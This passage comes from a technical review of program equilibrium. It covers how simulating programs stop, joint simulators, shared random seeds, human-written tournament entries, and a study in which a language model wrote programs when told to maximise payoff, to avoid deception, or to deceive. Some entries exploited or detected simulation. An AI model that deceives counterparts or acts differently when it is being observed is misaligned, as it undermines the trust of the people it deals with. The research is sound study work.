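The device also works well with outsiders, because it keeps count itself and no program can skip a level. When programs instead pass a shared list to one another, an outsider can remove too many numbers and skip the stopping point. But the device must be able to observe every program's computation. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that players without a trusted source of random signals could all use the same "natural" source of randomness. Such a source supplies only numbers and can't detect how deep a call is, so the programs would have to keep track of depth themselves, as they do with a shared list.

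### Stopping when players have secrets

DiGiovanni and Clifton designed their programs for games with private information. In their example, two countries dispute a territory, and only country 2 knows whether its army is strong. Inspectors could prevent a war by confirming its strength, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. Country 2 therefore refuses the inspection, and if its army is strong, the two may go to war. Both could do better if country 2 could disclose the information on condition that country 1 did not exploit it.

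Their folk theorem covers games in which players can make such conditional commitments. The equilibrium payoffs are exactly the feasible ones that give each player at least what that player could secure against punishment by the others. The punishers may share their private information with one another while hiding it from the player they punish. The proof uses commitment devices that recognise one another by identity, which makes them as brittle as programs that compare texts. The simulating programs implement the same idea more robustly.

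Private information makes stopping harder. The agreed strategy may depend on everyone's information, so a program that is due to stop still has to run the others' programs to find out whether they disclose theirs. Those calls may start further simulations. The device therefore also gives each program the next level's number. If that number is below ε, the program cuts off the others' disclosure programs as soon as they call anything else. The simulations are certain to end once two successive levels have numbers below ε. At ε = 0.1, this takes 110 levels on average, compared with 10 for a single number below ε.

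DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that these programs form an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than

δ = u((1 − ε)^−2 − 1)

by switching, where u is the largest payoff in the game. In a game with the pirates' top payoff of 14, δ would be 3.3 at ε = 0.1 and 0.28 at ε = 0.01. A pirate gains only 4 by defecting unpunished, so the guarantee says little unless ε is small. The folk theorem for programs with a shared list gives an exact equilibrium, but it requires payoffs strictly above the minimax level. DiGiovanni and Clifton also allow payoffs exactly at that level.

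### Reading probabilities instead of actions

Cooper and colleagues regard a further assumption as the more significant difference from their own work. They describe DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs as returning mixed strategies, meaning action probabilities that the other programs can read directly. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's own text, the programs return actions but randomise using a common signal that every call receives. In both versions, one call is enough to check whether another program is following the agreement.

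The trust game in which player 2 can be fair or greedy shows how much it helps to observe the probabilities of actions rather than only the actions. Suppose player 2's program is greedy a quarter of the time. If player 1's program observes one simulated action, it usually misses this, and player 2 averages 2.25 instead of the 2 from always being fair. If player 1's program can read the probability of 1/4, it keeps the money every time and player 2 gets nothing. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs can therefore look back one level and choose between two responses. Programs that observe only actions need a longer record, but they are easier to apply in practice, because a program that makes its random choices as it runs may never calculate the probabilities of its actions.

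### One simulation for everyone

With the joint simulation device that Kovarik and colleagues propose, the programs don't call one another at all. The device runs the following procedure.

1. With probability ε, start with an empty record.
2. Otherwise run this whole procedure again and take the record it returns.
3. Give the record to every player's program and collect their actions.
4. Add those actions to the record and return it.

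The actions in the outermost run determine the payoffs. If the procedure calls itself three times before it stops, those actions take place in round 4, as they do with a shared list when T = 3.

The procedure calls itself at most once per level, so it produces a chain regardless of the number of players. For ten players and five simulated rounds, the device runs 60 programs, including the ten real ones. With a shared list and no stored results, each of ten submitted programs would make 161,050 calls to reconstruct the same five rounds. The device has only one ε, so the players don't need to choose matching values. They also don't need to show one another their code.

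As with a shared list, expected payoffs equal ε times those in a repeated game that continues after each round with probability 1 − ε. Kovarik and colleagues prove this equivalence for any set of strategies, so the folk theorem for repeated games also applies here, for any number of players.

The equivalence applies to average payoffs, not to the payoffs in a particular game. Suppose two players take turns receiving 6 while the other gets nothing. In a long repeated game, each averages about 3 per round. With the device, only the last round counts, so one player gets 6 and the other gets 0.

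Kovarik and colleagues also check the equivalence from the point of view of an agent inside the game. Philosophers disagree about what probabilities an agent should assign when it may be one of several copies in the same situation. The disagreement matters little here because the agents act at most once after seeing any given number of simulations, so most of the proposed methods give an agent about to act the same probability, ε, of being in the real game.

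### What the joint simulator has to do

Kovarik and colleagues give an example to show that the device could exist. Alice and Bob each want to donate more to a charity if the other does too. Both authorise a third party, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf. Each submits a program that receives the donations from the nested simulations and outputs an amount. Cecile runs the procedure and donates what the outermost programs output.

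Alice and Bob have to trust Cecile to run their programs faithfully and pay the right amounts. Her computer also has to be secure, so that no program can detect whether it is in the outermost run. This is manageable here because the programs receive only a list of numbers. It would be much harder if the programs had to make the payments from their owners' bank accounts, because Cecile would need replicas of the banking systems that the programs couldn't distinguish from the real ones.

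Kovarik and colleagues suggest that cryptography might replace Cecile. The players would run the simulation jointly, and if one of them departed from the protocol, nobody would learn anything. The researchers leave the details to future work.

They also respond to the worry that folk theorems permit bad outcomes. A player has to agree to hand over a program, so they expect players to use the device only if everyone gains compared with the ordinary game. How much this helps depends on the game. In the two-player dilemma, the ordinary outcome is 1 each, which is also the minimax payoff, so requiring consent rules out almost nothing that the folk theorem allowed. The lopsided arrangement that gives one player 1.8 and the other 3.4 still meets this condition.

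### Why a fixed depth limit fails

Any real simulator has a limited budget. Suppose it runs at most three nested simulations and each goes ahead with probability 0.8. The players then face a repeated game of at most four rounds:

| Round | Simulated rounds in the record | Chance that this is the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.128 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.512 |

(Kovarik and colleagues give these weights, though the list of probabilities printed with them contains one 0.8 too many.)

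In the prisoner's dilemma, a player with three rounds in the record can tell that the game is real, and defects. But if everyone will defect in round 4 whatever happened before, a player in round 3 has nothing to lose by defecting too. The same then applies to round 2 and then to round 1, so nobody cooperates in any round. A higher limit doesn't help, because even in a dilemma of exactly 100 rounds, every Nash equilibrium has the players defecting in every round.

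The stopping probability doesn't have to be constant. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a person who has to pull a lever for each new simulation and eventually loses patience. Cooperation can survive this if there is always a high enough chance of another pull.

Some games, including the pirates' game, also allow cooperation with a fixed limit because they have several equilibria that the players can use as rewards and punishments in the last round. Suppose the pirates cooperate in rounds 1 to 3, and in round 4 a shared random number determines whether they play the equilibrium of the ordinary game in which all three hire the lawyer or the one in which pirates 1 and 2 take the gold. In round 4 they then get 11.5, 11.5 and 4.5 on average. If pirate 1 or 2 defects early, everyone hires the lawyer from then on, and if pirate 3 does, the other two take the gold.

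With the probabilities in the table, pirate 1 gains an average of 4 × 0.128 = 0.51 by defecting in round 3 and loses an average of 2.5 × 0.512 = 1.28. The other early defections don't raise the defector's average payoff either. The plan is therefore an equilibrium, with average payoffs of about 10.8, 10.8 and 7.2, though all three pirates cooperate in just under half of games.

### Random bits inside the programs

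The third source needs no device. In an appendix, Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player could choose a string of random bits, called a seed, and include it in the program they submit. Each program then reads all the seeds, combines them and uses the result to generate the same list of random-looking numbers.

They combine the seeds by exclusive-or (XOR), which gives a 1 in each position where an odd number of the seeds have a 1, and a 0 in every other position. If the three pirates submit 01, 11 and 10, the result is 00. To check whether pirate 1 could bias the result, we can look at the table, which shows it for every seed that pirate 1 might submit.

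| Seeds of pirates 2 and 3 combined | Pirate 1 submits 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| 01 | 01 | 00 | 11 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 00 | 01 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 | 01 | 00 |

Each column contains every result exactly once. If pirates 2 and 3 choose at random, the four rows are equally likely, so every result has probability 1/4 whatever pirate 1 submits. One randomly chosen seed is enough, even if the other two pirates work together. But the pirates must choose their seeds without seeing one another's, as they do if they all submit their programs at the same time. Lotteries that no participant can bias alone are an older idea, and Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) had already used them for players who submit commitment devices.

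The programmers still have to agree on where to put the seeds and how to turn them into a list, but this is much less than agreeing on an entire program.

### How a finite seed gives the game away

A seed of k bits can produce at most 2^k lists, so one of those lists must have the greatest time step. A program at that time step can't be in a simulation, because the program simulating it would have to be at a higher one, so it can defect safely. If all the programs at that step defect, those one step below have less reason to cooperate, and the incentive to defect can spread downwards as it does with a fixed depth limit.

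The differences are in how often the programs reach the limit and how easily they can recognise it. At ε = 0.1, the figures are roughly:

| Bits in the seed | Greatest time step | Chance that the real game is there |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 32 | 215 | 1 in 4 billion |
| 128 | 850 | 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ |

With at most three simulations, more than half of real games were at the limit, and any program could recognise the limit by counting to three. With a 128-bit seed, a player would have to generate about 3 × 10³⁸ lists to find the greatest time step by trying every seed. Cooper and colleagues therefore hope that long seeds would be very hard to exploit in practice. They also say that the potential gain goes to zero as the seeds get longer, but they don't prove either point and leave the idea for future work.

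Their sketch also leaves open how to keep a simulated program from reading the original seeds. If the seeds are in the code it receives, it can generate the full list and detect that its own list is shorter. To prevent this, the calling program could change the seeds in the opponents' code that it passes on, so that each simulation looks like a real game with a different combined seed.

Even then, a counting argument suggests that there are weak points besides the greatest time step. About a fraction ε of the combined seeds stop at once and start no simulations. Each of the others leads to one next seed, so at most a fraction 1 − ε of seeds can occur in a simulation. The rest, at least a fraction ε, occur only in real games. With 10 bits and ε = 0.1, that is about 102 of the 1,024 seeds. A program that could recognise them could defect without risk in one game in ten, and longer seeds wouldn't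 make such games rarer. As seeds get longer, the gain goes to zero only for a program that defects at the greatest time step alone. Long seeds would therefore protect the players only if they made the other seeds that reveal a real game hard to recognise.

Cryptography often relies on difficulty of this kind. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) shows that players with limited computing power can base their strategies in a repeated game on a small number of random bits, if secure pseudorandom generators exist. The result is encouraging, but players of an ordinary repeated game randomise to stay unpredictable, while these programs have to hide which games are real from opponents who can read the seeds.

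### When only one player simulates

Players need no coordinated stopping if only one of them can simulate the other, because that simulation doesn't start another. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied this case, with a cost for each simulation, in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023). Their main example resembles Alice's loan to Bob's robot. If a company's AI system cooperates with Alice, she and the company gain $25,000 each. If it defects, she loses $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the system first, which reveals its actual choice.

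If Alice cannot simulate the company's system, she walks away. If she can, there is an equilibrium in which she simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly, while the company instructs it to defect 7% of the time. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000. If simulation became cheaper, the company would defect less often, but Alice would simulate as often as before, because she has to keep the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

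Simulation can also hurt both sides. In another of their examples, two partners could start a profitable business, and one of them would then choose a password to protect the profits. If the other partner can easily simulate that choice and steal the money, they never start the business.

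## Tests with programs written by people and by language models

Since at least 2013, programmers have entered contests for programs that run one another's code, and language models have recently written programs for similar games. Some of these tests had dozens of entries, but every game had two players, so no program had to evaluate several others at once, as it would when many programs simulate one another. The tests show how simulation works when authors write independently and under a time limit, and their programs have bugs.

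### Two tournaments on LessWrong

In 2013 the online forum LessWrong held a tournament for the single-round prisoner's dilemma. Each entry was a function in the programming language Scheme that received its opponent's source code, could run that code on any input, and had ten seconds to return an action. Each program played every other program once.

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. The top three all ignored the opponent's code and chose at random, and the winner defected about 80% of the time. Random play is hard for a simulating program to handle. A program that ran the winner once and copied the result would cooperate in about 20% of games, and the winner would defect in about 80% of those.

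Chance also affected the ranking. Three entries that simply cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When a participant reran the tournament 100 times, each averaged about 26.1, and the original winner fell to third place. First place went to an entry by a participant called Quinn, which used delay to disadvantage programs that simulated it.

The second-place entry, by selbram, was probably the closest to an ε-grounded FairBot. It simulated its opponent and copied the result, subject to a check meant to catch programs that did not simulate in earnest. It also made a one-in-100 random draw, which may have served as a grounding probability. Selbram had expected many similar entries and much mutual cooperation, but the program defected in every game of the original tournament. Another simulating entry crashed whenever the program it was running tried to run code itself, as happens when two programs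 simulate each other.

The second tournament, in 2014, had eleven entries and matches of 100 rounds. Programs could not read their opponents' code, but they could run it against any history and opponent they chose. The organiser eliminated the lower-scoring half after each stage and ran the whole tournament 1,000 times. Two simulating programs, CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot, tied for first place, and a third, VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, came next. In 963 of the 1,000 runs, these three reached the final together and cooperated throughout.

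All three simulated the opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection, and defected if it would not. They avoided endless recursion by simulating a different situation from the one they were in, such as a later round or a match against a simple stand-in. The clearest example is a less successful entry. Before round 100, it simulated the opponent's move in round 100, and in round 100 it cooperated without simulating anyone. The known length of the match ended the recursion, but it also encouraged defection near the end, as fixed depth limits do in theory. Defections in the last two rounds were common, and an entry called TatForTit won 32 of the 1,000 runs by defecting then.

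### A contest with 240 characters per program

A later contest on the prediction-market site Manifold, *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, limited each entry to 240 characters of JavaScript. Each program received its opponent's code, the history of the match and a function for running any code. If both players cooperated, each got 2, and if both defected, each got 1. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got 0. Each match lasted a random number of games between 1 and 100. If a program took more than one second to answer, the organiser removed it and restarted the tournament.

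The organiser excluded eight of the 62 entries before the start, mostly for interfering with the tournament's own variables, and another twelve during play, mostly for syntax errors, which left 42. One entry was written to shut down the whole tournament if it detected that another program was simulating it, and the rules held the simulating program responsible. The organiser removed one entry "for daring to simulate" another, apparently the one that could shut down the tournament.

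The trap worked because the official function for running code differed slightly from the way the tournament ran the real programs. The winning program, written by a participant called Multicore, avoided the trap by building its own copy of the tournament's procedure, in which a simulated program could not detect that it was being simulated. The theory of simulating programs assumes that simulations are undetectable, but Multicore had to write a few dozen characters of code to make them so.

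Multicore's program simulated the opponent's current move and the two moves that would follow if the program defected twice in a row. It played tit for tat if the results were "cooperate, defect, defect", which meant that the opponent was willing to cooperate but would punish defection. Otherwise it defected. In the simulations, the opponent faced tit for tat instead of Multicore's own code, so an opponent that also simulated would not start an endless chain of simulations.

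The program scored 85 points, the runner-up 80 and plain tit for tat 66. If all 42 entries had always cooperated, each would have scored 84. Four entries cooperated only with particular opponents, including the winner. One participant had submitted three of the four to help a promising entry win, hoping to profit by betting on it. Multicore had not arranged this, and Multicore's analysis of 100 reruns suggests that the program would have won without their help.

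### How a time limit changes the incentives

Manifold also announced a sequel with a different rule for programs that fail to answer. These rules affect how authors write both programs that simulate others and programs that others will simulate.

| Contest | Time limit | Late program's result | Opponent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2013 | 10 seconds | As if it had cooperated | As if the late program had defected |
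| Manifold, first contest | 1 second | Removed from the tournament | The tournament restarts |
| Manifold, sequel | 1 second | 0 points | 3 points, whatever it did |

The 2013 rule was meant to ensure that nobody gained by making an opponent late, but Quinn still had a reason to do so. Quinn's program cooperated with programs that always cooperate. Against all others, it waited nine seconds and then defected. This was within the limit in the real game, but an opponent that ran the program twice would exceed its own ten seconds unless it cut the simulations short. Quinn expected such opponents to defect, which would leave each side with 1 point. The delay reduced the opponent's score to 0, which gave Quinn no extra points in that game but improved Quinn's place in the ranking. Players in program equilibrium don't have this motive, because each cares only about their own payoff.

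The delay can also make a program behave differently in a simulation than in the real game. A simulating program has to save some time for its own answer, so it can't give the simulated program the full ten seconds. A program that waits nine seconds can therefore defect in the real game but produce no answer in a simulation, without needing to detect whether it is being simulated.

When simulations are nested, the available time shrinks at each level. With a ten-second limit, if each program gives half its time to the program it simulates, the tenth level of simulation has about 10 milliseconds. With three players, if each program divides its time equally between itself and the two it simulates, the sixth level has about 14 milliseconds. The time limit therefore also limits the depth of simulation, and a program's response to an unfinished simulation serves as the grounding action. The 2014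 entries differed in this response. One cooperated if its simulation took more than 10 milliseconds, while VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot defected if its simulation did not finish. DavidMonRoBot spent only a few hundred milliseconds on simulation so that other programs would have time to simulate it. Authors who hope for conditional cooperation therefore have good reason to write fast programs.

Nested timers can also go wrong. While testing entries in 2014, a participant found a case in which one program ran a second under a time limit, and the second ran a third under its own time limit. The outer limit expired first, but the inner timer caught the signal. The second program therefore treated the third as having timed out, and it cooperated. As a result, the first program received an answer from a simulation that should have been cut off.

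In the Manifold sequel, a program earned 3 points for stalling its opponent and 2 for cooperating with it. The official simulation function gave programs some protection because it had its own adjustable time limit. But Multicore reported that calls regularly timed out after 200 milliseconds even with simple opponents, and that the new tournament code was at least a hundred times slower than the old.

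How much a time limit matters to two FairBots depends on how long each call takes. Suppose ε = 0.01, so that the average chain has 99 calls. If each call takes 10 milliseconds, a ten-second limit allows 1,000 calls, and only about one chain in 23,000 is longer. If each call takes a second, as it might with a large neural network, the same limit cuts off about 90% of chains. Raising ε to 0.3 would reduce that to 2% but would weaken deterrence.

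### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had the open-weight language model Kimi-K2 write Python programs for two two-player games, a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins. A player earns a point for collecting a coin of its own colour. When a player collects a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses two points, so a cooperative player collects only coins of its own colour.

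Each run had ten stages. Before writing a new program, each copy of the model saw its opponent's program from the previous stage and the results so far. The programs could also read each other's current code during play. The researchers told the model either to maximise its payoff, to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to use deception where it helps. They ran each pairing ten times.

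Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how much the programs relied on their opponents' code by tracing where it went inside each program. The programs used this code most in the first stage, and its use then dropped sharply. The measure covers any use of the code, so it doesn't show how often a program ran its opponent rather than searching its text. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model soon settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's past moves. These programs had up to nine rounds of past moves to respond to, while a FairBot simulates its opponent because it has none.

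The researchers describe one program that did simulate, written for the Coin Game under the deceptive instruction. It considered each of its possible moves, predicted the opponent's reply and chose the move with the best result. But it predicted the reply with a greedy rule rather than by running the opponent's submitted program.

The main results are average payoffs rather than cooperation rates. All three types generally did best against the cooperative type, which the other two moderately exploited. The deceptive programs did not do much better than their opponents. The researchers then used the payoffs from these pairings to calculate how a mixed population would change if the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative programs was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Each game in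 these populations still has only two players.

In a separate test, twelve language models read 239 published programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they scrambled all the names in the code. The researchers established the correct answers by running the programs, so the test also compared reading code with running it, though it wasn't designed to. One run is enough to get the correct answer for the 154 programs that don't use randomness, so simulation would have been more reliable than reading for those. The models were less accurate on the other 85, where one run might not be enough either. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and current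 models would probably do better.

Duclaux and colleagues wrote a library for Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. The library can also represent programs that simulate other programs, but the researchers' results concern pairs of programs that search for proofs.

### What a test with three or more programs would have to measure

We found no experiments in which three or more programs simulate one another. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list the restriction to two players as a limitation of their work and suggest studying larger groups, in which two agents might, for example, team up against a third.

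Each game in such a test should have a single round, like the one in the 2013 tournament, so that programs can't respond to earlier moves. The test should also include more than one game. For example, the theory predicts that with private random numbers, simulating programs can sustain cooperation in the linear public goods game but not among the three pirates. Testing both games would show whether programs written by people or language models follow that pattern.

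The simplest quantity to measure is how many other programs each program runs directly. It matters because Cooper and colleagues showed that an average above one can prevent the programs from halting. Researchers could count these calls before the contest by running each program with simple stand-ins for its opponents.

During the contest, the researchers would need to record how often all the programs finish in time and how the number of calls varies. The average could be misleading. When three programs each simulate both others at ε = 1/2, the true average is infinite, so the measured average would tend to rise with the number of games. The share of runs that exceed 100 or 1,000 calls would be more informative.

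The test software would also have to let programs store results across nested simulations. Suppose ten programs share a random list and use ε = 0.05, each program has ten seconds, and each call takes 10 milliseconds. The programs finish in time in more than 99% of games if they store results, but otherwise they run out of time whenever they look back three rounds or more, which happens in 86% of games.

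To test whether the programs are in equilibrium, which a ranking wouldn't show, researchers would have to replace one program at a time, keep the others fixed and check whether the player who switched earns more. They would also have to search hard for profitable replacements, perhaps with the help of language models.

Some profitable replacements would be much harder to detect than others. With private random numbers, a pirate who defects half the time against programs that hire the lawyer gains an average of 1.25 per game, and that gain would reach twice its standard error after about a dozen games. A farmer who shirks on the flood wall in 2% of games gains only about 0.008 per game when the others respond equally often, and that gain would take more than 7,000 games to reach twice its standard error. A tournament of a few hundred games could therefore make an unstable arrangement look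 stable.

Researchers should record how often a simulation's action differs from the real program's, and why. A mismatch could come from private random numbers, a time-out or a bug, and each needs a different fix.
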